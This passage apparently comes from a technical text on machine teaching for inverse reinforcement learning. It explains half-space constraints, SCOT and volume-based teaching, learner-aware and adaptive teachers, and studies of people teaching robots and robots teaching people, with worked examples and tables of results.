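Yuan and colleagues then asked 20 university students to teach both kinds of learner on 5 × 5 maps of good, bad and neutral tiles. At each step, the students saw the learner's current estimate of the rewards and picked the most helpful of ten arrows. The teacher-aware learner inferred the rewards more accurately and then earned more (p < 0.01 for both), though it did worse than with a machine teacher. The students didn't have to follow its model of the teacher exactly for it to benefit. But when a program picked the arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more, because it treated meaningless choices as deliberate.

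## Finding the smallest set of demonstrations that fixes the reward

On the six-tile board, the pedagogic teacher gives up 2 points to show that both colours are safe, but a teacher who can choose where to start can show this without losing any points. From the top left tile, the goal is three moves away, and the route over purple and then orange is as short as any other. That route is optimal only if both colours are safe, so a learner that assumes an optimal teacher can rule out the other three candidates after one demonstration.

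Machine teaching for IRL is the search for demonstrations like this one. The teacher knows the reward function and the learner's algorithm, and looks for the fewest demonstrations that will make the learner behave correctly. Every demonstration is optimal and the teacher chooses only which situations to demonstrate, whereas the teachers in Ho and colleagues' model of showing may act suboptimally to make a point.

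Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

minimise |D| subject to w\* · (μ\* − μ̂) ≤ ε, where ŵ = IRL(D).

D is the set of demonstrations, w\* are the true weights, and ŵ are the weights the learner infers from D. The average feature counts of the optimal policies for w\* and ŵ are μ\* and μ̂, so the left side of the inequality is the learner's regret. The teacher only needs every reward function consistent with the demonstrations to have the same optimal behaviour as the true one, so the teacher doesn't try to convey w\* exactly.

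### How a choice rules out weights

With a weighted sum of features, the value of action a in state s is w · μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) is the discounted feature counts expected after taking a and then following the teacher's policy. If an optimal teacher takes a when b was available, then a is at least as good as b, so

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

The weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a plane through the origin, a region called a half-space. Each further choice adds another half-space, and the learner keeps only the weights that lie in all of them. The remaining region is a cone, because multiplying the weights by a positive number preserves every inequality.

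Ng and Russell showed that a policy is optimal under exactly the reward functions that satisfy the inequalities for every state and action. Brown and Niekum call this set of reward functions the policy's behavioural equivalence class. A few demonstrations usually leave a larger set of possible reward functions that contains this class, and the teacher has finished when the two sets are the same.

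How much a demonstration reveals about the reward can depend heavily on where it starts. In Brown and Niekum's example, a grid has one grey tile and five white ones, and the discount factor is 0.9. From the top right tile, the optimal policy takes two extra moves to avoid the grey tile, which implies that the penalty for grey is at least 2.539 times the penalty for white. A demonstration from a different tile reveals only that grey is no better than white, so the two penalties could still be equal.

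### A map with five kinds of fork

A made-up map with three features shows how the half-spaces fit together. Each move has a penalty of m, stepping on an orange tile adds a penalty of o, and stepping on a purple tile adds a penalty of p. The true values are m = 1, o = 3 and p = 5. All paths end at the same goal, there is no discounting, and the branches at each fork rejoin, so the learner only needs to compare the two branches.

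| Fork | Options | Teacher's choice | Half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross orange, or walk two extra moves | walk | o ≥ 2m |
| 2 | cross orange or purple, equally long | orange | p ≥ o |
| 3 | cross purple, or walk six extra moves | purple | p ≤ 6m |
| 4 | cross purple, or walk two extra moves | walk | p ≥ 2m |
| 5 | cross orange, or walk six extra moves | orange | o ≤ 6m |

At fork 1, for example, the chosen branch has two more moves and one fewer orange tile than the alternative. The difference in feature counts is (2, −1, 0), and its dot product with the weights (−m, −o, −p) gives the constraint −2m + o ≥ 0.

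The last two half-spaces are redundant. If purple is at least as bad as orange, and orange is at least as bad as two moves, then purple is at least as bad as two moves. Fork 5 follows from forks 2 and 3 in the same way. The other three are necessary. Only the ratios of the penalties matter, so we can set m to 1. The values of o and p that satisfy every constraint form a triangle with corners at (2, 2), (2, 6) and (6, 6). A learner that picks any point inside this triangle will choose correctly at every fork. On an edge of the triangle, two branches tie, and the learner might pick the wrong one.

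The same kind of fork can occur in several places, so different paths can include some of the same kinds of fork. Suppose the teacher can demonstrate four paths. The table lists the forks on each path and the share of possible values of o and p that remain after one demonstration, first if the learner knows that neither penalty is above 8, then if it knows that neither is above 12.

| Path | Forks | Necessary half-spaces | Share left, limit of 8 | Share left, limit of 12 |
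|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5 | 1 | 38% | 28% |
| B | 1, 2 | 2 | 28% | 35% |
| C | 3, 4 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| D | 2, 5 | 1 | 47% | 38% |

### Shrinking the region

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, measure the learner's uncertainty by the volume of the surviving region. Their algorithm draws random weights from a bounded cube and counts how many satisfy all the inequalities so far. For each possible starting state, it finds the optimal path that would remove the most surviving samples on average, then demonstrates the best of these paths. It repeats this until the surviving share falls below a threshold.

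This method is greedy, since it always takes the largest immediate improvement. A demonstration never removes more volume later in the sequence than it would have removed earlier. By a standard theorem for functions with this property, if the teacher's policy is deterministic, the greedy method removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as much volume as the best set of the same size.

Cakmak and Lopes tested the method on two maps with three features and two reward functions each. On the first map, one demonstration was enough for either reward function. The algorithm started it where two routes to the goal were about equally good. A choice between nearly equal options gives an inequality that the true weights only just satisfy. The plane bounding that inequality passes close to the true weights, so it rules out more of the wrong ones. With random starting points, the learner needed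 about 16 times as many demonstrations on the first map and about 8 times as many on the second to perform similarly, even though those demonstrations were also optimal.

On the map with five kinds of fork, when the limit is 8, the method picks path B and then path C, which together cover everything necessary. When the limit is 12, it picks A first because A removes the most volume, and it then needs both C and another path. Raising the limit therefore increases the number of demonstrations from two to three, even though the limit gives no information about the teacher's behaviour at any fork.

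The threshold is also hard to set. With a limit of 8, a threshold of 30 per cent stops the method after path B, and the learner may walk six extra moves to avoid purple. A threshold of 10 per cent can never be met, because the final triangle is 12.5 per cent of the square. Brown and Niekum point out this problem and two more. Estimating volumes by random sampling fails when there are many features, and the method can wrongly report complete certainty if two actions are equally good. If o were exactly 2, a teacher could demonstrate both branches of fork 1. The learner would then know that o = 2m, which is a line with no area, so the method would stop even if the learner knew nothing about purple.

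### Covering the half-spaces

Brown and Niekum avoid volumes by treating the task as a set-cover problem, where we have a list of items and a collection of sets and want the fewest sets that include every item. The items are the necessary half-spaces, and each possible demonstration is the set of half-spaces it reveals. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true reward function, and the feature counts μ(s, a) for every state and action.
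2. List the half-spaces for all the policy's choices.
3. Remove the redundant ones.
4. Generate optimal paths from every starting state and record which of the remaining half-spaces each path reveals.
5. Pick the path that reveals the most uncovered half-spaces, and repeat until none are left.

The third step uses linear programming, a standard way of finding the lowest or highest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. To test p ≥ 2m, the algorithm leaves it out and finds the lowest value of p − 2m that the other half-spaces allow. That value is 0, so the others already guarantee p ≥ 2m and the algorithm can discard it. If the algorithm leaves out p ≤ 6m instead, the others allow p to exceed 6m, so it must keep that half-space.

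On the example map, SCOT picks path B, which covers two of the three necessary half-spaces, and then path C. It uses no limit on the penalties and no threshold. Without the third step, it would start with path A, which covers three of the original five half-spaces, and would need three demonstrations in total.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single move. They gave the demonstrations to a Bayesian IRL learner and checked how often it chose a suboptimal action.

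| Method | Moves demonstrated | Wrong actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 19.6% | 1,621 s |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.97 s |
| SCOT without removing redundancy | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12.4 s |
| Random optimal moves | 17.7 | 10.1% | under 0.001 s |

The volume method found smaller sets because it stopped too early, and it took nearly three hours with the largest sample. The comparison with random moves is a better test of what careful selection adds, because the number of moves is almost the same. SCOT reduced the learner's errors from about one action in ten to one in 150.

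Using single moves weakens the theory slightly. The half-spaces are based on following the teacher's policy after the move, but the learner works out a separate optimal continuation for each candidate reward function. A learner that sees only one move may therefore keep some candidates that the half-spaces exclude. Complete paths to the goal avoid this problem when moves are deterministic, because the learner also sees what the teacher does next.

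### How close to the smallest set?

The greedy method's factor of 1 − 1/e applies to covering as much as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. The guarantee for covering everything is weaker, although Brown and Niekum state that the size of SCOT's teaching set is within that factor of the minimum. Suppose six half-spaces are necessary, and two paths cover all six between them, three each. If another path covers two from each group, the greedy method picks it first because it covers four. It then still needs both of the other paths, so it uses three demonstrations when two would be enough.

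Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, analyse the same geometry for a learner that copies the teacher's choices without inferring a reward function. They prove that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard, so an efficient method that always finds it is unlikely to exist. Their bound on the greedy method's excess grows with the logarithm of the number of half-spaces one demonstration can cover. The greedy method may do much better in practice, since it found the minimum every time on a family of test problems where they could work out the minimum.

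Teaching sets can also be small. In one of Bharti and colleagues' examples, a board has six slots, each either empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The rule is to pick the most valuable diamond, or the rightmost of these if several are tied. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two are enough to teach the rule. On one, the best diamond is in the first slot and a slightly less valuable one is in the last, so the learner finds out that value matters more than position. The other board has a tie. Two boards are enough because the learner scores each slot with a weighted sum of its position and the diamond's value. A learner that considered more complicated rules would need more examples.

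### A learner that expects informative demonstrations

Brown and Niekum also build a pragmatic learner, which assumes that its teacher selects demonstrations as SCOT does. They add a term to the Bayesian IRL likelihood:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D, R)) × the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the moves in D.

To calculate the gap for a candidate reward function R, the learner finds the optimal policy for R and runs SCOT to find the demonstrations that a good teacher of R would have given. It takes as many of these as there are paths in D and uses the angles between the planes to measure how closely their half-spaces match the full set for R. It then measures the match for D in the same way, and the gap is the difference between the two measurements. A large gap means that someone teaching R would probably have shown something else. λ is the learner's confidence that the demonstrations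 are informative. If λ is 0, the learner uses standard Bayesian IRL.

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a row of orange, white and black tiles and a single short demonstration that fits several policies. The standard learner considers all of them equally likely. The pragmatic learner favours the policy under which orange and black are equally good and both better than white. If black had been best everywhere, an informative teacher would have started at the far left and walked all the way to the right.

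They also tested both learners on a simulated task of moving a ball across a table into one of four bins, with 50 random reward functions. The pragmatic learner reached the same performance with fewer demonstrations. However, SCOT selected the demonstrations, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was correct. The test shows how much a learner can gain from a teacher who selects demonstrations this way, but a human teacher may select them quite differently.

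### More maps and more kinds of feedback

Teaching that is perfect on one map can fail on another. A learner in the fork example may have settled on o = 3 and p = 3.5, which lies inside the triangle. If it then finds a purple tile that it could avoid with four extra moves, it will cross the tile and end up 1 point worse off than if it had gone around, because the true penalty is 5. The first map had no fork that could distinguish a penalty of 3.5 from one of 5.

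*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to teaching on several maps. It proves that in some cases no amount of feedback on one map is enough. Suppose the features of two paths on a second map differ in a way that never occurs on the first. Then there is a direction in which changing the weights doesn't affect any comparison on the first map. A large enough change in that direction reverses a preference on the second map, and the learner has no evidence against the new weights. For example, the learner can't learn anything about the penalty for purple tiles from a map that has none.

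Their teacher can also say which of two paths is better, correct a path the learner took, or press an emergency stop, which implies that staying put would have been better than continuing. If the teacher makes no mistakes, each of these kinds of feedback also produces half-spaces.

Larian and colleagues compared types of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, on a small map with two features. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible reward functions for every number of queries from 1 to 20, because each one compares the chosen actions with all the alternatives along the way. Comparisons nearly caught up after 15 to 20 queries, and with unlimited feedback they constrain the reward function the most, because they can rank two bad paths, which an optimal demonstration never does. That ranking makes no difference on the original map, but it could matter on a map where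 the good path is blocked.

Their algorithm, Hierarchical SCOT, first picks maps greedily until the chosen maps contain every half-space available in training, then picks feedback from those maps the same way. They evaluated it on two sets of 50 maps, one of ordinary grids and one with lava to avoid, and held out 10 maps from each set for testing. The comparison method picked the same amount of feedback at random. With Hierarchical SCOT, the learner had no regret on the held-out grids and almost none on the held-out lava maps, while random selection left some regret with every kind of feedback. Hierarchical SCOT also used slightly fewer maps, for example 5.5 instead of 7.1 when teaching by demonstration on the lava maps.

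Emergency stops were the least reliable kind of feedback. On one set of 50 lava maps, they left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three kinds left none. Each stop provides information only about the path the learner was on.

The random baseline is quite weak because it chooses both the maps and the feedback badly, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from choosing good maps, the new part of the method. A teacher that picked maps at random and then used SCOT on them would have been a useful comparison. Larian and colleagues also report that their method covers all the half-spaces while random selection covers few, but the method's full coverage was guaranteed because it runs until it has covered them all.

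### Why not hand over the reward function?

SCOT needs the true weights as input, so the teacher could presumably send them to the learner instead of showing demonstrations. If both teacher and learner are machines that use the same features, that would be easier.

The objection fails when the learner is a person, because people can't do much with a list of weights. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* compares this to a geologist who knows how to classify rocks but has to teach students by showing them samples. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) still uses the half-spaces to measure how informative a robot's demonstrations are, assuming that people learn from them by IRL. How well this works depends on how closely people's learning resembles IRL.

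A person teaching a machine usually can't write down the reward weights and so can't run the algorithm. But researchers can run it on test problems where they know the reward function, and the size of the smallest teaching set is then a lower bound on how many demonstrations this kind of learner needs. Brown and Niekum used SCOT this way to evaluate active learners on 100 random grids. A strategy that asked about the states where the teacher's action was hardest to predict did no better than asking at random. Another, which asked about the states where the learner's policy might lose the most reward, came close to SCOT.

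Since SCOT is greedy, its set may be larger than the minimum, so its size only approximates the lower bound. The bound also assumes that the learner uses only the half-spaces. A pragmatic learner, or one that starts with only a few candidate reward functions, could learn from fewer demonstrations. A long path and a single move also count as one demonstration each, unless we count moves instead.

The smallest teaching set can also serve as a benchmark for human teachers, as in Cakmak and Lopes's study of 80 people who chose where demonstrations should start. Software drew the optimal path from each chosen tile, so everyone's demonstrations were optimal. The benchmark is less suitable for people who act freely. Someone who steps onto a purple tile and back to show that it is safe teaches a literal learner something useful, but the half-spaces are computed as if every move were optimal, so the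 detour would lead to wrong conclusions about the reward.

Even if people can't compute a teaching set, a machine could show them an example of one. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* suggests having the learner tell the teacher that a threshold of 0.3 could be taught with examples at 0.29 and 0.31. The teacher can then do the same for the threshold they have in mind. A robot could similarly invent a reward function, run SCOT on it, and show a person the resulting demonstrations before asking for theirs.

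The best examples also depend on the learner's algorithm. The same overview considers teaching the line y = θx. A learner that uses ordinary least squares needs only one point on the line, but ridge regression pulls the estimate of θ towards zero. Suppose θ is 2 and the ridge penalty is 1. Given the true point (1, 2), the ridge learner infers a slope of 1. To make it infer 2, the teacher has to give it a false point, such as (1, 4). A learner that uses least squares would infer a slope of 4 from that point.

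## Adjusting demonstrations to the learner's progress

If a teacher mistakes a least-squares learner for a ridge learner and gives it the false point (1, 4), the learner ends up with a slope of 4 instead of 2. The teacher can discover the mistake with one question, by asking for the value of y at x = 1, because a ridge learner will answer 2 and a least-squares learner will answer 4. The teacher can then add the true point (10, 20), which brings the least-squares slope down to about 2.02.

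A closed-loop teacher relies on corrections like this one. Its model of the learner may be wrong about what the learner believed at the start, how the learner updates its beliefs, or what it has picked up elsewhere, and observing the learner can reveal these mistakes. Observation adds nothing if the teacher already knows the learner's starting point and update rule, and the rule is deterministic, because the teacher can then plan the whole series of demonstrations in advance.

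### Steering the learner's weights

Kamalaruban and colleagues consider one teacher who knows everything about the learner and another who has to find out by testing it. The learner uses a variant of maximum-entropy IRL that handles one demonstration at a time. It keeps a single set of reward weights λ, and after each demonstration ξ it changes them to

λ − η(μ_L − μ_ξ).

Here μ_ξ denotes the feature counts of the demonstration, μ_L denotes the counts the learner would expect if it started from the same place and followed its current policy, and η is the step size. If the learner would have driven over more grass than the teacher did, it lowers its weight for grass.

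The fully informed teacher begins by finding target weights λ\*, under which this learner would earn about as much as the teacher does. It then looks through its own optimal paths from every starting point and picks the one that will leave the learner's weights closest to the target. If g stands for μ_L − μ_ξ, this means minimising

η²‖g‖² − 2η(λ − λ\*) · g.

The second term favours demonstrations that push the weights towards the target. The first term penalises large pushes, which might overshoot it.

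The testing teacher doesn't know the learner's weights, step size or update rule. After every B demonstrations, it has the learner perform the task k times from each starting point and estimates the learner's policy from these tests. It then demonstrates the task from whichever starting point has the largest difference between the learner's total reward and the teacher's.

A made-up example shows how the two rules can disagree. A learner driver gives grass and carpool lanes weights of 0. The target weights, which are also the true rewards, are −1 for grass and −2 for carpool lanes. On one road the learner would drive over six more grass tiles than the teacher, and on another it would enter two more carpool tiles. The initial squared distance between the learner's weights and the target is 5.

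| Demonstration | Reward the learner is losing | Squared distance afterwards, η = 0.5 | Squared distance afterwards, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass road | 6 | 8 | 4.16 |
| Carpool road | 4 | 2 | 4.24 |

With a step size of 0.5, the grass demonstration lowers the grass weight to −3, far past the target. The informed teacher foresees this and picks the carpool road. The testing teacher picks the grass road because the loss of reward is larger there, and leaves the learner further from the target than before. With a step size of 0.1, overshooting isn't a problem and both teachers pick the grass road. Knowing the update rule is therefore most useful when the learner changes a lot after each demonstration.

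Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the informed teacher can bring the learner's total reward within ε of its own with a number of demonstrations that grows only as log(1/ε). Halving ε therefore adds a fixed number of demonstrations. The proof assumes that the learner's reward function changes smoothly with its weights, and that the teacher knows a set of weights that would make the learner perform within ε/2 of the teacher. It also assumes that the teacher always has a demonstration available that pushes the learner's weights almost straight towards this target.

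That last condition is very strict. The deviation allowed by the proof shrinks with the fourth power of ε, so a teacher who wants to halve the loss is allowed only a sixteenth of the deviation. Because the teacher can only show its own optimal behaviour, it may have nothing suitable to show when the choice of starting points is limited. The experiments are probably a better guide to practice than the proof.

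### Driving lessons

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested both teachers on a simulated road with lanes 20 cells long. Hitting a pedestrian gave a reward of −10, hitting a car −5, and driving on grass −0.5. The first experiment used 40 lanes of eight types. The learner had already seen demonstrations on four of the types, so it could avoid cars and stones. It still had to learn to avoid grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of carpool lanes.

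Over ten runs, the informed teacher brought the learner's weights to the target fastest. The testing teacher was slower, but clearly faster than one who picked demonstrations at random. On the carpool lanes, the learner's loss of reward fell faster with the testing teacher than with the informed one, because the testing teacher picks demonstrations by how much reward the learner is losing, while the informed teacher uses only the distance between weights. The testing teacher mostly chose lanes that required skills the learner lacked. It tended to repeat the same type of lane five times in a row because it tested the learner only after every five demonstrations.

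These tests take up a lot of the learner's time. The learner had to drive five times from each starting point. On 40 lanes, that makes 200 test drives for every five demonstrations, but the comparison counts only the demonstrations. This is reasonable for a program that can drive in simulation with little time or computation. A human learner would probably benefit more from spending that time on further demonstrations.

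In a second experiment, the teacher liked the carpool lane (+1) unless police were present (−5). A learner that used a weighted sum of features couldn't represent this preference. It made no progress on the lanes with police, so its loss there stayed the largest and the testing teacher kept demonstrating those lanes. Overall, the learner did worse than with random demonstrations. The problem disappeared when Kamalaruban and colleagues gave the learner a more flexible reward function. The teacher could also have avoided the problem by moving on when the loss hadn't fallen since the last test.

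### Hard for the learner, easy for the teacher

The testing teacher needs to know the true reward function, and its rule comes without a convergence guarantee. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, propose a rule that needs only the policies of the teacher and the learner. They define a demonstration's difficulty for someone as 1 divided by the probability that they would take all the same actions. The teacher then picks the demonstration with the highest ratio of the learner's difficulty to its own, which is the product over all its moves of

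π_T(a | s) / π_L(a | s),

where π_T is the teacher's policy and π_L is the learner's current one.

If the teacher would follow a path with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.3, the ratio of the teacher's probability to the learner's is 3. Another path might be harder for the learner, who would follow it with probability 0.1, but also unusual for the teacher, who would follow it with probability 0.2. Its ratio is only 2, so the teacher prefers to demonstrate the first path.

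This rule doesn't depend on how much each mistake matters. Suppose a learner drives onto the grass half the time when it has the chance and hits a pedestrian a fifth of the time, while the teacher never does either. The ratios are 1/0.5 = 2 for a demonstration with grass and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for one with a pedestrian, so Yengera and colleagues' teacher starts with the grass. With the rewards from the driving task, the average losses are 0.25 for grass and 2 for pedestrians, so Kamalaruban and colleagues' testing teacher would start with the pedestrian. The ratio also multiplies along a path, so ten moves that are each 1.2 times as likely for the teacher as for the learner give a ratio of 6.2, more than a single move that is five times as likely.

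Yengera and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions they describe as mild, a maximum-entropy IRL learner converges about as quickly under the rule as with the informed teacher. Each demonstration removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error, even though the teacher doesn't need to know how the learner updates. They derive the same ranking for a learner that copies the teacher's actions without inferring a reward function. The analysis assumes that the teacher observes the learner's policy exactly, which in practice would again require tests. A learner without a teacher can use the rule to order existing demonstrations if someone supplies a measure of each one's difficulty for the task.

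### A learner that lacks some features

Watching the learner can also reveal a problem that more demonstrations won't solve. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with a row of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner tries to match the teacher's feature counts, but it can only tell whether it is in the middle cell.

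An optimal teacher goes right and moves back and forth between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run. A learner that goes left and moves back and forth between the first two cells would visit the middle equally often. As far as it can tell, this is a perfect copy, but it earns −0.75 per step. A teacher who knows about the problem can instead move between the middle cell and the one to its right. The learner will either copy this correctly and earn 0.25, or mirror it and earn −0.25. The demonstration is worse but so much safer that the worst outcome improves. (If the learner is equally likely to go either way, it earns 0 on average with both teachers, so the second teacher protects only against the worst case.)

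Haug and colleagues define a quantity called teaching risk to measure how serious such a mismatch can be. Let A be the matrix that turns the full list of features into what the learner sees, and let the true weights w have length 1. The teaching risk is

ρ = max w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The vector v is a change in feature counts that the learner can't see, so ρ measures how much such a change can affect the reward. If the learner simply lacks some features, ρ is the square root of the missing features' share of the total squared weight. In the five-cell example, all the weight is on missing features, so ρ is 1, its maximum. It would fall to 0.77 if the learner could also recognise the rightmost cell, and to 0.45 if it could recognise both end cells.

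Suppose the learner matches the teacher's counts to within ε, as far as it can see them. Haug and colleagues prove that their true rewards then differ by less than

ε/σ + ρD.

D is the largest possible distance between the feature counts of two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A scales any change at right angles to the invisible ones. More demonstrations can reduce ε but do not affect ρ. Haug and colleagues therefore suggest that the teacher also tell the learner about missing features, for example by adding a sensor to a car, and begin with the feature that reduces the risk most.

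The calculation requires the teacher to know what the learner can see. If the learner watches a demonstration of going right and then confidently goes left, a teacher who doesn't know might guess that something is missing from the learner's view.

### A learner with limits of its own

A learner may also be unable or unwilling to do what the teacher demonstrates. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that shows a vegetarian how to cook roast chicken. The vegetarian won't learn to make anything they want to eat, however well the robot cooks.

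They tested this on 10 × 10 grids that contained stars worth 1, plus signs worth 0.9 and dots worth 0.2. Objects reappear after the learner collects them, so the best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. Four of the five learners preferred to avoid cells of certain colours. These cells were near the stars and, for three of the learners, also near the plus signs. One teacher ignored these preferences and demonstrated the optimal policy. The other predicted what each learner would do after a given demonstration and chose the demonstration that would lead to the most reward.

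| Learner | Reward after optimal demonstrations | Reward after demonstrations that allow for its limits |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Two limits | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Four limits | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Five limits | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Six limits | 0.00 | 1.30 |

Optimal demonstrations were almost useless to every learner with limits. An expert who goes to a star and stays there provides no evidence that plus signs are nearly as good, so a learner that avoids the star doesn't know to choose a plus sign instead. With a teacher who allowed for its limits, the learner with two limits earned 7.20, exactly nine tenths of the unrestricted learner's 8.00, as we would expect if it had settled for plus signs.

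Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that, without feedback, a teacher who doesn't know the learner's limits generally can't do better than ignoring them. They propose two ways to use feedback. In the first, the teacher tracks which feature counts the learner might be able to achieve. Whenever the learner falls short of a demonstration, the teacher rules out a half-space of counts and demonstrates the best behaviour that remains. Once the learner can match a demonstration to within ε, its reward is within ε of the most its limits allow. In the second, the teacher demonstrates something slightly better than what the learner just did. The learner improves in every round, provided the teacher can always find such a demonstration.

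In tests on the learner with two limits, both methods soon performed nearly as well as a teacher who knew the limits from the start. With the first method, the learner did slightly worse when teaching continued past the third round, because the program only approximated the learner's responses, which misled the teacher about what the learner could do.

### One set of demonstrations for several learners

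A class of learners can share a set of demonstrations if they all draw the same conclusions from it. On the map with five kinds of fork, paths B and C give every exact IRL learner the three half-spaces it needs. The learners can start with different beliefs, as long as none of them has ruled out the true penalties, because the differences only mean that some learners already know part of the lesson.

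Sharing a demonstration is harder when learners see different features. Suppose one learner can't tell orange from purple and assumes a single penalty c for coloured tiles. To help the others narrow down the two penalties, the teacher crosses an orange tile to save four moves, then takes four extra moves to avoid a purple one. The colour-blind learner infers c ≤ 4m from the first choice and c ≥ 4m from the second, where m is the penalty for one move. It concludes that c = 4m, but the true penalties are 3m for orange and 5m for purple.

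Differences in how learners update cause similar conflicts. In the driving example, the grass demonstration brings a learner with a step size of 0.1 closer to the target and pushes one with a step size of 0.5 further away. The teacher can resolve this by picking the carpool road, which helps both, although it helps the slower learner slightly less.

Tschiatschek and colleagues also tried a conservative teacher that accounted for all six limits with every learner. Any of the five learners could follow its demonstrations, but the learner with two limits earned much less than it did with the adaptive teachers. A learner that exactly matches the teacher's feature counts earns the same reward as the demonstration, so demonstrations designed for the most restricted learner limit what the others can earn. When no single demonstration suits everyone, the teacher may do better to start with demonstrations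 that help the whole class and then teach the rest individually.

### Learners that show what they have understood

So far the teacher has had to find out what the learner knows. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) points out that people often have to stop teaching to test a robot, and instead uses the robot's gaze to give them feedback while they teach.

Such signals can also mislead. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 published papers on people teaching robots. They classified each system by how often the robot's learning was updated (never, once after the session, after each episode, or continuously) and by how often the robot appeared to the teacher to be learning. Some of the robots didn't learn at all, but followed scripts or moved their gaze responsively. Teachers still exaggerated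 their actions and adjusted their timing for these robots, although this had no effect on what the robots did later. A few systems combined continuous learning with feedback at particular moments. Another only appeared to learn continuously, because of its gaze.

Dallas and colleagues also found that robots that learned only after the session tended to receive repetitive demonstrations, and that adding feedback or questions during the session improved the results. But the questions also gave the robots new information, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from teachers adapting. Dallas and colleagues took the papers from the reference list of a single earlier article and describe their analysis as preliminary.

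Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, tested a learner that corrects its teacher's model of what it believes. Their example is a household robot that several family members teach to lay the table. One teaches it where the mug goes, and another, who was away at the time, later teaches it the same thing. Mirenzi and Admoni use the term "teacher-model drift" for the gap between what the learner believes and what a teacher thinks it believes.

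Their teachers show ordered pairs of examples, such as two arrangements of the table with the better one marked. Like a choice in a demonstration, each pair rules out a half-space of reward weights. Mirenzi and Admoni measure drift in bits, where one bit corresponds to halving the possibilities. If eight equally likely reward functions remain in the teacher's model but only two in the learner's, the drift is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. The teacher would expect a pair that rules out four of the eight to provide 1 bit of information, but it provides none if the learner has already ruled out those four.

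Before a teacher's turn, the learner can show a pair of its own, called an understanding statement, to convey something it has learned. One kind summarises the learner's average belief. The other, called ToM-2 (second-order theory of mind), depends on what the learner thinks the teacher thinks it knows. To make a ToM-2 statement, the learner considers the statements consistent with its own beliefs and picks the one that should remove the most outdated possibilities from the teacher's model. In a simple example with 2 bits of drift, the ToM-2 statement removes all 2 bits and the summary removes 0.68.

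In simulations with between 10 and 30 features, four teachers took turns of two rounds each. The table shows how many rounds per feature the learner needed to reach an alignment of 0.8. Alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights the learner considers possible.

| Who chooses the pairs | Rounds per feature |
|---|---|
| The learner | 1.6 |
| Teachers who receive no statements | 1.1 |
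| Teachers who receive ToM-2 statements | 0.95 |
| Teachers who always know the learner's beliefs | 0.8 |

With 20 features, this comes to about 32, 22, 19 and 16 rounds. ToM-2 statements therefore recovered about half of what the teachers lost through drift. Summaries helped with 10 features, but with 20 or more they were no better than silence.

Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. In each condition, participants taught eight of the 16 rounds, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons were hidden. The robot's final alignment was higher with ToM-2 statements than with no statements (d = 0.30, p = 0.006) or with summaries (d = 0.24, p = 0.018). Both effects are small, as measured by d, the average difference within participants divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

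Final alignment also depends on the co-teacher's rounds, so Mirenzi and Admoni separately measured how much regret the participants' own lessons removed. On this measure, ToM-2 statements did better than no statements (d = 0.24, p = 0.038), but not significantly better than summaries (d = 0.07, p = 0.476). Participants had to restate every statement in their own words before continuing, which may have made them think harder about what the robot knew. Only the comparison with summaries controls for this extra attention. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that a learner's reports of what it knows improve teaching than that those reports have to be tailored to the teacher.

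### Robots that teach people

Apart from the vegetarian, every learner in this section has been a program whose update rule the experimenters wrote. None was a language model, even in the most recent studies. Yengera and colleagues' rule might suit one, because language models assign a probability to any sequence of actions written as text. Teaching people is a more demanding test, because a robot can only guess how they learn.

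*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports two online studies in which 162 participants watched a simulated robot in three simple grid games and then predicted its best path on new maps. In the first study, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per game. One group saw the demonstrations that SCOT selected as most informative for an exact inverse reinforcement learner, and the other groups saw demonstrations with medium or low information. The SCOT group predicted 61 per cent of the paths correctly, compared with 65 per cent for the medium group and 67 per cent for the low group, but the differences weren't statistically significant. People also tended to rate the demonstrations as less informative the more information they contained.

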